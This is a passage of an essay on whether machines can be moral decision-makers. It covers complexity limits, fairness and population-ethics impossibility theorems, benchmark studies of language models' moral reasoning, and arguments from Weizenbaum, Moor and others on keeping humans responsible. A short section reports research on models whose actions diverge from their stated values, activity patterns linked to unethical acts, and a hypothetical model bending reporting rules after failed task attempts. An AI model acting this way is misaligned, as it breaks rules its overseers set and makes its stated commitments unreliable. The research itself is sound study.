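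The amount of computation required is therefore a weak reason to prefer a human decision-maker. A person who judged one flood plan per second would need 34 years to go through the plans for 30 measures, while the council's computer would need about one second. People may know shortcuts that a particular machine lacks, such as which measures no sensible council would combine, but no result in complexity theory implies that only people can use them.

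### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Until October 2026, computer scientists widely used an assumption about how long some of these problems must take to solve. It concerned 3-SAT, the standard example of an NP-hard problem. The input is a list of conditions, each with up to three ways to meet it, such as "evacuate the care home, keep the riverside road open, or don't open the school". The task is to determine whether any set of yes-or-no choices meets every condition.

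Trying all the choices for n variables takes about 2ⁿ steps, but faster methods exist. Cook (2026), in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, describes one from 1985 that takes about 1.618ⁿ steps, multiplied by the length of the formula. For 90 variables, this reduces the time from 39 billion years to roughly 200, ignoring the formula's length. The Exponential Time Hypothesis is the conjecture that such improvements can only lower the base, because for some constant c greater than 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps in the worst case.

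The exponential time hypothesis (ETH) is false. OpenAI released a refutation found by its AI, and Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives another. An internal Claude model found the core algorithm in Anthropic's refutation without human input. Both companies also produced computer-checked versions of their proofs. Researchers soon found simpler proofs, including an 18-page one by Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass that Cook describes in *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026).

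In OpenAI's algorithm, the exponent is roughly n × log log n / √(log n), which grows slightly more slowly than n, so the running time is less than exponential but still much more than polynomial. This corrects a detail in Stenseke, who describes the running time of intractable problems as exponential or worse. The algorithm also removes the support for many estimates of how long other problems must take, because those estimates assumed the hypothesis. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), also on Computational Complexity, points out that the estimates may still be correct.

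The refutation barely weakens the case against perfect moral machines. 3-SAT and the other NP-hard problems are still NP-hard, and whether P equals NP is still an open question. Computational Complexity adds that the algorithm brings no improvement for some well-known NP problems, such as Subset Sum, the problem of deciding whether some of the numbers on a list add up to a given total. Translating Subset Sum into 3-SAT adds so many variables that the gain disappears.

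The algorithm does not speed up practical work either. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from the proof's parameters that the algorithm just tries every possibility unless the input has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

### Error rates that cannot all be equal

More computing power would not help if the requirements conflicted. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) gives the best-known example, using COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely defendants are to reoffend. If two groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect prediction cannot have the same false positive rate and false negative rate for both groups and also be right equally often when it labels someone in either group high-risk. The result applies to any imperfect yes-or-no prediction about two groups in which the predicted outcome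 occurs at different rates.

Suppose a ministry's program flags benefit claims that probably contain a mistake, and the ministry freezes payment on those claims until someone has checked them. Four numbers describe how this works out for a group of claimants:

- p, the base rate, is the share of the group's claims that really do contain a mistake.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged claims that contain a mistake.
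- FNR, the false-negative rate, is the share of mistaken claims that the program fails to flag.
- FPR, the false-positive rate, is the share of correct claims that it flags anyway.

These are always related by

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

The formula can be derived by counting claims. Out of N claims, the program rightly flags p × (1 − FNR) × N. For each of these, it wrongly flags (1 − PPV)/PPV others. The false-positive rate is the number of wrongly flagged claims divided by the number of correct claims, which is (1 − p) × N.

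Now suppose half the claims from people with irregular earnings contain a mistake, because their forms are more complicated, but only a fifth of the claims from people with a steady salary do. The ministry wants the program to be equally reliable for both groups, so it requires a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2 for each.

| Per 1,000 claims | Irregular earnings | Steady salary |
|---|---|---|
| Claims with a mistake | 500 | 200 |
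| Mistaken claims flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Correct claims flagged | 100 | 40 |
| All correct claims | 500 | 800 |
| False-positive rate | 0.20 | 0.05 |

A person with irregular earnings who fills in the form correctly is four times as likely to have their payment frozen as a salaried person who does the same. Rewriting the program could not make the false-positive rates equal while keeping the other two rates at these values. All three rates can match across the two groups only if the groups have equal base rates or the predictions are perfect.

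In the COMPAS data, 51 per cent of Black defendants reoffended, compared with 39 per cent of white defendants. If the positive predictive value and false-negative rate had been the same for both groups, the false-positive rate would have had to be about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants.

People disagree about whether this difference is unfair. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) argues that unequal false-positive rates need not mean that a tool overestimates the risk in one group. A tool that uses stride length to predict whether people are tall will wrongly classify a larger share of short men than of short women as tall, yet a given score is no more likely to be wrong for a man than for a woman. Similarly, a flag from the ministry's program means an 80 per cent chance of a mistake in either group.

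A false-positive rate can also fall without anyone being better off. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) explains that the rate falls if the number of people wrongly detained stays the same while the number who would not reoffend grows. The ministry could lower its rate in the same way by encouraging people with irregular earnings to submit hundreds of simple claims that the program never flags, but the same 100 people would still have their payments wrongly frozen.

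These are good reasons not to treat equal false-positive rates as the whole of fairness, but both FPR and PPV seem to matter. An official reviewing a flag wants to know how likely it is to be right, which is the PPV, while a claimant who has made no mistake wants to know how likely she is to lose her money for a month, which depends on the FPR.

Making the error rates equal also has drawbacks. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example with base rates of 50 per cent in group A and 30 per cent in group B. With the same cut-off score for both, the false-positive rates are 26.7 and 9.3 per cent. Lowering the cut-off for group B raises its false-positive rate to 26.9 per cent and makes the false-negative rates nearly equal as well. But this adds false alarms in group B without reducing them in group A. By the formula, only about 54 per cent of the flags in group B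 would then be correct, compared with 73 per cent in group A.

Besides choosing which rate to equalise, the ministry could make the conflict less serious without changing the formula. It could simplify the form for irregular earnings, which would bring the base rates closer together, or collect better evidence, which would reduce errors of every kind. It could also keep paying claimants while it checks their claims, so that a false alarm would do them much less harm.

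### Values that no ranking can satisfy

Moral philosophers have found conflicts of the same kind between values, and Peter Eckersley drew attention to them in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2018). Many AI systems maximise an objective function, a formula that scores every outcome. Eckersley argued that systems making high-stakes decisions about human lives should not have an objective function in the strict mathematical sense, because of impossibility theorems in population ethics, which compares outcomes with different numbers of people.

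The philosopher Derek Parfit discovered the best-known of these conflicts. A version with numbers goes as follows, where a wellbeing of 0 means a life that is just not worth living:

1. Start with a million people whose wellbeing is 100 each.
2. Add another million people at 10, without affecting the first million. The new lives are worth living and nobody is worse off, so the outcome seems no worse than before.
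3. Now give all two million people a wellbeing of 60. The total, the average and the equality all increase, so this seems better still.
4. Repeat the process, each time doubling the population and giving everyone 60 per cent of the previous level. After ten rounds, about a billion people live at a level of about 0.6, so their lives are barely worth living.

If every step was an improvement, or at least no worse, the last outcome must be better than the first. Parfit called a conclusion like this repugnant, and many people judge the million flourishing people to be the better outcome. But no consistent ranking can include both that judgement and all twenty judgements about the steps. Later philosophers, notably Gustaf Arrhenius, proved more general theorems from weaker assumptions.

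Eckersley proposes making the machine's objectives uncertain instead. The machine could leave some pairs of outcomes unranked, or spread its confidence over several complete rankings. The impossibility theorems then set a minimum on this uncertainty. The example has 21 judgements, and every ranking violates at least one of them. The probabilities that each judgement is wrong must therefore add up to at least 1, so at least one of them must be 1/21 or more. But the machine can still be about 95 per cent confident in each judgement, which seems a fairly accurate description of the way many people feel about the paradox.

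The proposal works only if the uncertainty changes what the machine does, for example by making it avoid drastic or irreversible acts or ask someone. If the machine instead averages the scores that the different rankings assign and picks the outcome with the highest average, it has a single ranking again, and that ranking violates one of the judgements.

Some philosophers would keep a definite objective and accept the repugnant conclusion, because they think total wellbeing is what matters and intuitions about enormous populations are unreliable. The theorems don't refute this position, since they show only that at least one of their conditions must be given up. The theorems also matter less for most everyday decisions, such as whether to grant a benefits claim, because these hardly affect how many people will ever exist. A system that advised a government on climate or family policy might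 affect that number a great deal.

Chouldechova's formula and Parfit's paradox apply to people as well as computers. If caseworkers checked the same claims by hand and froze payment wherever they suspected a mistake, the same formula would link their error rates. A philosopher or a parliament that ranked populations would have to give up one of the 21 judgements, just as a machine would. Eckersley's warning explicitly covers rigidly rule-based bureaucracies as well as AI systems.

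Putting a person in charge would therefore not remove these conflicts, and it might make them harder to see if nobody recorded how often each caseworker was wrong about each group. Someone still has to decide how many wrongly frozen payments to accept and which claimants should bear them. The theorems do not establish whether a programmer, a caseworker, a minister or the claimants should make that decision.

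## Tests of moral judgement and conduct in AI systems

Researchers test large language models to find out how well a particular model handles moral questions. Theorems about computation do not show this, because they apply to good and bad decision-makers alike. Most of these researchers study the answers that models give, but some also examine how models act.

### What passing or failing can show

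When a model fails a test, researchers learn that one model went wrong with one kind of prompt. Such results become outdated quickly, because developers release new models every few months and can train them to avoid published faults.

Success on these tests is harder to interpret than failure. People usually learn what someone thinks by listening to them, but a language model may produce fluent moral advice without any understanding. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, call the impression of a mind behind such text "linguistic pareidolia", by analogy with seeing faces in clouds. They accept that some machines may have some of the abilities people see in them, but think fluency is weak evidence of this.

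Haas, Bridgers and colleagues published *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* in *Nature* in February 2026. According to UAB Reporter (2026), the news site of a co-author's university, they argue that existing tests measure moral performance but cannot establish moral competence, because the tests do not show why a model gave an acceptable answer. They also think evidence of competence is probably the best evidence that a model will perform reliably at scale.

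They see three main obstacles to testing for competence. The most obvious is that a model can imitate good answers, because the text it learns from includes the standard moral test questions and experts' comments on them. Researchers therefore need new questions that a model cannot answer well by guessing what people want to hear.

Another obstacle is that many features of a situation can matter morally, depending on the context. Lying to one's spouse is usually wrong, but not when it protects a surprise party, and the day of the week makes no difference. A good test would vary both relevant and irrelevant details and check that the model's answer changes only when it should. Models' brittleness also complicates such tests. Some models have given opposite answers to the same question depending on whether they had to choose from a list or reply briefly in their own words.

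The remaining obstacle is that moral norms differ between cultures and areas of life. Clever question design cannot remove it, and Haas and colleagues suggest that a global effort to develop tests for particular cultures may be needed. Joshua May, a co-author, does not believe that current AI systems are morally competent, but says that future ones might be.

### Early tests and their blind spots

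Delphi, one of the first systems to attract attention, is a language model that Jiang and colleagues trained in 2021 on ordinary people's judgements about everyday situations. It was good at predicting common verdicts, but Kilov, Hendy and colleagues object in *Discerning What Matters* (2025) that prediction is not moral reasoning. A program that perfectly predicted how people answer arithmetic questions would also reproduce their mistakes. Other researchers used moral Turing tests, in which people compare answers from humans and machines without knowing which is which. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), Aharoni and colleagues report that people rated a model's moral explanations more highly than human ones, although they could tell which came from the machine. Models later did well even against a professional columnist, as Scientific American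 reported in *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*. These ratings measure one form of moral performance, which is how good the advice seems to readers.

*Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) reviewed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that tested the moral competence of language models. All but one asked for verdicts, and 52 compared the verdicts with a reference answer, often one from online workers. Using a reference answer is reasonable when a case is clear, but sensible people disagree on many moral questions. Only ten papers checked whether a verdict was one that a reasonable person could hold. Thirty-three papers asked models to justify their verdicts, but none investigated whether the justifications were the real basis for the verdicts, so all 69 lacked the most direct evidence of moral competence.

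The review's main criticism is that researchers identify the moral problem and select the relevant facts before the test begins. In one published case, a technology reviewer with a large following finds that a company's new product may harm its users, and she must decide whether to criticise it publicly or stay silent to protect her relationship with the company. The case includes only relevant details. A real reviewer would first have to notice the danger among specifications, emails and marketing material, and then recognise that it raised a moral question. Snoswell and colleagues found only one paper that gave models a raw stream of information, and only three that tested whether a model could tell when it needed to know more.

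### Answers that change with the wording

In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) compared models with people in four studies. In the first, 285 Americans and four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, responded to 13 moral dilemmas and nine problems that set self-interest against the good of a group (Dolan, 2025, *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*). The models gave more altruistic answers than people did on the group problems. In the dilemmas, they had a stronger preference than people for doing nothing, even when acting would have helped more people.

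The models also tended to answer "no", however the question was worded. A model with this bias may say no when asked whether to report a colleague's fraud, then contradict itself by saying no when asked whether to keep quiet about it. Cheung and colleagues confirmed both this bias and the bias towards inaction with reworded dilemmas and 474 new participants, and then with everyday conflicts from an online forum. People share the bias towards inaction to some extent, but they showed no general preference for "no".

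Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' moral answers could change when the options were labelled "(A)" instead of "Case 1", a difference with no moral relevance.

The last of Cheung and colleagues' studies suggests that these failures are not inevitable. The researchers compared three versions of the model Llama 3.1. The version trained as a chatbot showed both biases, but neither appeared in the version trained only to predict text or in one that other researchers had trained further on data from psychology experiments. The developers had apparently introduced the biases while trying to make the model behave well, so a different kind of training might avoid them.

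### Noticing what matters

Kilov and colleagues tested whether models do well partly because researchers have selected the relevant facts for them. They divided moral competence into five tasks: identifying the morally relevant features of a case, weighing them, explaining why they matter, reaching a conclusion, and recognising what further information might be needed. Six models and a group of ordinary people performed these tasks on 12 published cases. Another 590 people compared the answers in pairs and chose the better one for each task.

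No model did significantly worse than people on any task, and four did better at identifying relevant features. The researchers then repeated the experiment with 12 cases from an unpublished collection, removing morally loaded language and including irrelevant details. This time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 did significantly worse than people at identifying the relevant features, while the other three did about as well.

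This partly fits Graff's prediction that learning machines may generalise badly to new situations, but the differences were small. Kilov and colleagues gave each system a score β such that system i should win a comparison with system j with probability

1/(1 + e^−(βᵢ − βⱼ)).

People had a score of 0. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the weakest system, scored −0.35 for identifying features, so assessors would prefer its answer to the human one about 41 per cent of the time. The best model scored 0.33 on the published cases, so assessors would prefer its answer to the human one 58 per cent of the time.

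The human answers were also better than typical. For each published case, the researchers picked the best of four to six people's responses, but they used the first response from each model. They selected human answers for the new cases in the same way. This makes the models' success in the first experiment more impressive and their failure in the second less worrying.

The cause of the change between the experiments is also unclear. The second set of cases had more irrelevant details, but it was also new to the models, and most of its assessors lived in Britain instead of North America. A better comparison would use the same new cases with and without the irrelevant details.

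Kilov and colleagues also included answers from professional philosophers in the second experiment, and assessors did not rate them significantly higher than those from ordinary people. Training in moral philosophy may not help with such cases, or the assessors may not have recognised when it did. If they missed such differences, their choices may also be a poor measure of moral competence in machines.

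### Irrelevant stories and stable lists

Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, compared the same cases with and without irrelevant material. They collected 30 short stories and 30 pictures, a third pleasant, a third neutral and a third unpleasant. A story might describe a picnic, getting ready for work or a foul smell. They placed each one ahead of moral questions from existing collections and measured how the probability of each answer changed.

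Some changes were large. When one option was clearly better, such as helping the victim of a hit-and-run instead of ignoring them, an unpleasant story reduced Llama 3.2 3B's probability of choosing it by an average of 30 percentage points. The "3B" stands for three billion parameters, the numbers set by training, which is very few by current standards. When Gemma 3 4B judged other people's behaviour, unpleasant stories raised the probability of the verdict "wrong" by 48 points.

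Llama, a small model, may have had trouble with any extra text rather than responding to unpleasant content as a person in a bad mood might. Compared with a neutral story, an unpleasant one lowered the probability of the better choice by at most nine percentage points in any model. So at least two-thirds of Llama's fall also occurred when the story was about something like getting ready for work. Gemma's harsher verdicts did depend on the unpleasant content, since they were 53 points more likely than after a neutral story.

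Instructions to ignore irrelevant context did not reliably help. Letting one small model reason before it answered did not help much either. Its written reasoning was about whether an earlier experience with an untidy roommate would have put the user in a bad mood, and so what the user was likely to do. This suggests that reasoning helped little because the model was predicting a character's behaviour when it should have been deciding what was right.

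Three of the four models in the main experiments had only three or four billion parameters, and the effects on the larger GPT-4.1 were consistently smaller. Shaw and colleagues say it is unclear how far their results apply to more powerful models. They also point to experiments in which people became more helpful when they smelled cinnamon rolls and less helpful near a noisy lawnmower. Critics dispute some of this research, but if it is right, a moral agent does not have to be completely immune to irrelevant influences.

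Kilov and Lazar, who worked on the pessimistic 2025 experiments and review of 69 papers, also contributed to some of the more optimistic research. They helped to create MORPH-1K, a set of 1,000 moral cases. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (Kilov, Guyot and colleagues, 2026) used it to test eight recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Each model listed the morally relevant features of a case, first from the case alone and then with irrelevant material added, which included the 30 stories from Shaw and colleagues, extra details and unrelated chat histories.

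To avoid having to decide which features were correct, the researchers assumed that a model which recognises what matters will list much the same features with and without the noise. Another program converted each feature into a series of numbers representing its meaning, so that the researchers could score the similarity of any two features from −1 to 1. They matched each feature on one list with the most similar feature on the other, then averaged the scores. They also compared lists for unrelated cases to find the minimum score that any meaningful similarity would have to exceed for each model.

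The average similarity between the lists of features that the eight models produced with and without noise was between 0.80 and 0.86, compared with minimums of 0.57 to 0.69 for unrelated cases. A much weaker model with half a billion parameters sometimes scored no higher than the minimum, which shows that the measure can detect at least severe failures. Noise often changed the number of features listed, but Kilov, Guyot and colleagues think this mostly reflects how finely the models divided up the same content.

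The measure could still miss a serious mistake. Suppose a model lists ten features of a benefits case, and noise causes it to leave out the most important one, that the claimant is about to be evicted. If the other nine features match at 0.86 and the closest match for the missing one is 0.61, the average is 0.835, far above the minimum, even though the model has missed the reason to act quickly.

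A model's answers can also be stable without being correct. A model that listed "fairness", "harm" and "honesty" for every case would be perfectly stable but have no moral sensitivity. Kilov, Guyot and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend checking the quality of some answers directly.

The two studies are compatible. Shaw and colleagues mostly tested small models and measured which option the models chose, while Kilov, Guyot and colleagues tested larger ones and measured which features the models listed. A model might list the same features every time and still choose differently after reading about a foul smell. Testing which options the larger models choose after reading the same stories would show whether this happens.

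### Comparing models with philosophers' criteria

In *MoReBench*, Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2025) tried to grade moral reasoning without requiring a particular verdict. They had 53 experts in moral philosophy write 23,018 criteria for judging answers to 1,000 dilemmas. Some dilemmas were everyday ones, such as whether to eat an unappealing meal a friend had cooked. Others made the AI the decision-maker, such as a research agent that could bend reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children. Each criterion had a weight from −3 to +3, based on how much meeting it improved or worsened an answer. Another language model then checked which criteria each answer met.

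Using half of the dilemmas, Chiu and colleagues examined the reasoning that 14 models wrote before their answers. The models met about 81 per cent of the criteria on avoiding harmful advice, but only about 48 per cent of those on logically weighing considerations. Chiu and colleagues give 41.5 per cent for logical weighing in their discussion, but their results for the individual models average 47.9 per cent. They also found almost no correlation between overall scores and results on tests of mathematics, programming or general knowledge. Smaller models often scored higher than larger ones from the same developer.

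Chiu and colleagues suspect that smaller models scored well because they wrote out more intermediate steps, which gave them more chances to meet a criterion. When the researchers corrected for length, the largest model scored highest in four of the five model families in which they had compared sizes. The uncorrected scores therefore may not show that moral reasoning lags behind general progress in AI.

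Good human reasoning also scored far below perfect. For 30 dilemmas, Chiu and colleagues had experts write roughly 500-word examples of high-quality reasoning. These scored 0.53 out of 1 on average, and equally careful arguments for the opposite conclusions scored 0.55. The similar scores suggest that the criteria did not favour one conclusion. Because both scores were low, a model can miss many criteria and still reason about as well as an expert with limited space.

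Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, think that the original test asked too little of the models. The philosophers had set out to list everything a good answer should cover, whereas the models had simply responded to the dilemma. Zhu and Lazar therefore asked models to write criteria themselves and checked how many of the philosophers' points these contained. The results for 100 dilemmas were much better than for the models' ordinary answers:

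| Model | Philosophers' points in the model's criteria (%) | Score of the model's ordinary answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0 | 70.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0 | 68.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6 | 71.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.2 | 53.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 85.7 | 54.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83.1 | 58.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81.2 | 54.4 |

The models also raised points that the philosophers had left out. Zhu and Lazar had chosen dilemmas that favoured the philosophers, but still counted 5,748 such points across 11 models, compared with 2,542 that only the philosophers had made. Some of the models' extra points were general advice about reasoning, such as separating facts from assumptions, and Zhu and Lazar accept that these may not all be moral considerations.

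The new scores are hard to judge because tiny models did nearly as well as the best ones. Llama 3.2 3B captured 81 per cent of the philosophers' points, and two of the other small models beat Gemini 2.5 Pro. The gap between these small models and the larger ones was much clearer in their ordinary answers. Moral knowledge may be so common in text that even small models acquire it, or a long list of sensible criteria may match many of the philosophers' points whatever the dilemma. Comparing the philosophers' criteria with a model's criteria for a different dilemma, much as MORPH-1K compares unrelated cases, would help to distinguish these explanations.

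Llama 3.2 3B's choices also changed more than any other model's when Shaw and colleagues added unpleasant stories to clear-cut cases. It could apparently name most of the considerations a philosopher would mention and still be much less likely to help an injured person after reading an irrelevant story, so a model that can list moral considerations will not necessarily be guided by them.

Zhu and Lazar also argue that many of the philosophers' criteria were too specific. The original instructions called for criteria that most good answers would meet. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro judged that 44 per cent of the criteria broke this rule and rewrote them. The average score of 13 models then rose from 70.9 to 89.3. The increase was similar for every model, so there is little sign that GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro favoured themselves in the rewriting.

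However, general criteria are easier to meet, whatever the quality of the reasoning. In a benefits case, "explains that freezing the payment could lead to eviction" might become "considers the effects on the claimant". More good answers would meet the new version, but so would vague ones. On the revised test, the small model Gemma 3 4B scored 89.0, less than a point below GPT-5.4. The test is good evidence that models can produce a competent basic analysis, but it can hardly show which reasons best.

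Zhu and Lazar do not claim to have shown that models have full moral competence. Their results concern tidy written dilemmas, and they say a model could do well on these and still fail in messier situations. They also leave open whether models reach their judgements for the right reasons. Even so, their work and the experts' own scores undermine the claim that models are clearly bad at moral reasoning.

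### From answers to acts

People can know that an act is wrong and do it anyway, and the same may be true of AI models. Snoswell and colleagues think that models understand morality much better than they act on it, and see this as an opportunity because developers could use that understanding to train better behaviour.

Several recent studies compare models' statements with their actions. Shaw and colleagues cite two from 2025, by Shen and colleagues and by Li and colleagues, which found differences between models' stated values and those implied by their actions. *Would ChatGPT Let Me Eat My Dead Dog?* examines both judgement and action in GPT-5 and two older models, using taboo acts that most people condemn although they harm nobody. Such cases are useful because a model might call an act wrong but help with it, or call it permissible but refuse to help. In the second case, the refusal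 would probably come from a trained restriction, not from the model's moral judgement.

Research on the internal workings of models may help explain such gaps. Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) identified patterns of activity in a language model that correspond to emotion concepts. Shaw and colleagues report that, in this study, patterns related to desperation were found to be a possible driver of unethical acts. The finding suggests that researchers can sometimes look for the causes of a model's conduct directly, without relying on the model's own explanation, although it does not show that the model feels desperate.

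Few of the papers that Snoswell and colleagues reviewed tested conduct directly. Of the 69 papers, 66 used fixed cases, and only two put models in interactive scenarios where the situation could change. Even the MoReBench dilemmas that put the AI in charge test only what a model writes about them. A model that refuses to bend a reporting rule in a written dilemma might still bend it after several failed attempts to finish a real task, and a fixed case cannot reveal this.

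### What would establish a lasting limit

A long series of test results might establish that machines will continue to fail, but one low score cannot. Researchers could write new cases each year and give them to both people and the latest models. They would need to use the best available prompts and let developers train models specifically for the task. If the gap between models and people in moral judgement or conduct stayed the same while the models kept improving at other work, this would be good evidence of a limit on the present way of building AI.

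The evidence would be stronger if someone could explain the failure. An explanation might identify something that training on text and rewards cannot provide, and predict which new cases the systems would get wrong. Without one, researchers cannot rule out that a new training method would fix the failure, just as better training could remove the chatbots' preference for "no".

No result so far meets this standard. Kilov and colleagues found significant failures to identify relevant features in only three of six models, all of which are now old. Shaw and colleagues found their largest effects in very small models. MoReBench scores don't correlate with scores on other tests, which looks more like a lasting limit because it suggests that general progress might not help. However, MoReBench scores depend heavily on answer length and the wording of the criteria.

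The gaps between models' stated values and their actions could matter more in practice, because they concern conduct. But the two studies that Shaw and colleagues cite date from 2025, and Snoswell and colleagues think developers could use models' moral understanding to train better behaviour. New experiments would have to test whether the gaps persist after such training.

Showing that a machine had become morally competent would be equally difficult. Researchers would have to establish that the considerations it cited to justify a decision had produced that decision. They could change one consideration at a time and check whether both the decision and the conduct that followed changed accordingly. They could also look inside the model to see whether the same consideration played a part each time. These tests would provide evidence about why the machine made a decision, which high marks for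 moral advice cannot provide.

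## Whether limits on machines show that a human must decide

Suppose that one of the arguments succeeds and no machine is a moral agent. A ministry that pays benefits would still not know whether a caseworker has to sign every refusal. Getting from the limit to the caseworker takes a longer argument:

1. No machine is a moral agent.
2. Only a moral agent may make certain decisions.
3. So no machine may make those decisions.
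4. Somebody has to make them, and humans are the only moral agents available.
5. So a human must make them.

The second step, the linking premise, is a claim about what people ought to allow, not about what machines can do, so no theorem or test result supports it. The fourth step is also less obvious than it looks. If List is right that organisations can be moral agents, the ministry itself could be one, and it might decide claims through its software much as it now does through its staff.

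### Weizenbaum's prohibition and Moor's reply

Joseph Weizenbaum gave an early and forceful version of the linking premise. He was a computer scientist at MIT who wrote ELIZA in the 1960s, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by turning what people typed into questions. He was startled by how quickly people became emotionally involved with it, and he set out his objections in a 1976 book, *Computer Power and Human Reason*. According to the Social Science Research Council's page about the book, its main distinction is between deciding, which is calculation that a programmer can automate, and choosing, which takes judgement and draws on things that are not mathematical, such as emotions.

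Weizenbaum accepted that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgements, and may sometimes get them right, but he objected that they do so "on bases no human being should be willing to accept". *The Limits of Computation*, a paper on ELIZA, quotes this passage along with his 1972 complaint that no human is responsible any longer for a machine's output, which leaves people no basis for challenging it. According to Front Porch Republic's *When Humans Prefer a Machine* (2025), he was even willing to consider a sufficiently advanced robot a kind of animal. Better technology would not have changed his mind, because his objection did not depend on machines being incompetent.

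Moor (1979), in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?*, replied that an outsider to human life can still be competent. A foreign doctor may treat people in a remote community better than anyone who lives there, and a computer may be very good at choosing drugs for bacterial infections even though it never has one. MYCIN, a program of the time, chose such drugs using more than 200 rules, and experts found 75 per cent of its recommendations acceptable in a preliminary evaluation.

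Moor also asked what Weizenbaum meant by "bases". If he meant the machine's internal workings, Moor thought they mattered little as long as the machine performed well. If he meant the reasons the machine can give, people can examine those, and a computer might conceivably support a judicial sentence with detailed precedents and a superb theory of justice. Moor therefore argued that delegating decisions to a computer should depend on its tested competence. A record of right and wrong decisions is enough where standards are clear, as in betting on horses, but where they are fuzzy, as in a professor's grading, people also have to examine the justifications. Justifications are weaker evidence of competence now than in 1979, because language models can write fluent ones for almost anything.

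Moor then rejected three rules for keeping decisions in human hands. Under the first, humans would keep any decision they want to make, but a computer that made much better diagnoses could save many lives. Under the second, humans would keep whatever they do better, but some work is so dull or dangerous that a slightly less competent machine may be the better choice. The third and most plausible rule is that people must always be able to override a computer. Moor imagined self-driving cars that greatly reduced road deaths except when passengers took over, and he thought there would then be a persuasive argument for not letting them take over.

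The only decisions Moor reserved for people were what their basic goals and values should be and how to rank them. People judge all other decisions by these goals, so they have no further goal by which to test a computer's competence at choosing them. People also want computers to work for human ends. This reasoning does not use the linking premise. Moor thought computers lack moral responsibility, but his prohibition would apply equally to a morally responsible machine, because the goals would still belong to people.

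Johnson (2025), in *Moor's 'Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?'*, argues that nobody can keep the choice of values away from computers in this way, because values are intertwined with computer decision-making. For example, the cut-off score in the program that flags suspicious benefit claims determines how many honest claimants lose their money for each mistake the program catches. If people set the cut-off, they make that choice themselves, but a program that learns from old cases also picks up trade-offs that nobody set, such as how much hardship excuses a late form. The ministry can at best look for such trade-offs and decide about the ones it finds, which is a much messier task than Moor described.

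### Decisions that people make in advance

The linking premise cannot mean that a moral agent has to be present whenever a machine does something morally important. When a fire breaks out in a library at night, the heat sets off a sprinkler, and the water may save the building but ruin a thousand books. Nobody thinks that a moral agent should have stood by the valve to weigh the building against the books. People made that judgment when they installed the system.

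Alrawashdeh (2023) gives a more careful version in *Moral Responsibility and Decision-making Computers*, distinguishing original from derivative decisions. An original decision requires independent thinking, while a derivative one carries out an original decision already made. A sport's governing body makes original decisions when it writes the rules, and a referee makes derivative ones when applying them. Similarly, a university makes an original decision when it sets admissions criteria, and its tutors make derivative ones when they pick the applicants who best fit those criteria.

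Responsibility for a derivative decision often lies with whoever made the original one. In Alrawashdeh's main example, a young woman arrives at a hospital with chest pain. The hospital's guidelines treat patients of her age and sex as low-risk, so the nurse places her far down the queue, and she has a heart attack while waiting. If the guidelines were flawed, whoever wrote them is responsible, not the nurse who followed them. Alrawashdeh concludes that computers may make derivative decisions if a person is willing to take responsibility for them, but that only moral agents should make original ones, because otherwise the people harmed would have nobody to blame.

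This version works well for the sprinkler, but most official decisions are partly derivative and partly original. Checking whether a claimant's income is below a set figure is derivative, but deciding whether she had a good excuse for applying late is partly original, because the statute doesn't define a good excuse. Alrawashdeh calls judges' decisions derivative, yet Aristotle's good judge has to decide what the legislators would have wanted in a case they never considered. Alrawashdeh admits that the line is blurry. If moral judgement can't be codified, the line is also blurry for any rule that uses a word like "reasonable" or "fair".

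If the young woman had turned grey and begun to sweat, most people would expect the nurse to move her up the queue, whatever the guidelines said. A human in a derivative role is useful partly because they can notice when the original decision does not fit. That is a reason to let someone interrupt the procedure, which is a much weaker requirement than having someone approve every step.

Machines that learn are harder to classify. Suppose the benefits program has learned from a hundred thousand old decisions to be lenient with claimants who were in hospital. Nobody chose that policy, although it reflects what many caseworkers did. If the program extends the same leniency to people in prison, it is unclear whether anyone made the original decision.

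### The responsibility gap

People normally hold the manufacturer or operator of a machine responsible for what it does. But if the machine learns as it operates, they may be unable in principle to predict its behaviour, and Matthias (2004) argued in *The responsibility gap* that it is then unfair to hold them responsible. If the machine isn't a moral agent either, nobody can fairly be blamed. Matthias thought society would have to accept such gaps in responsibility or give up learning machines, and he thought the second was unrealistic.

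Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied a similar argument to war. If an autonomous weapon committed what would normally be a war crime, one could blame its designers, the officer who ordered its use or the machine itself, but Sparrow argued that none of these answers is satisfactory. In his view, fighting a just war requires that someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths in it, so using such weapons would be unethical.

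This would be a reason to keep a person in charge of each attack, since whoever approved it could be responsible for it. But approval closes the gap in responsibility only if it involves real control. An official who signs whatever appears on the screen may just become a convenient person to blame.

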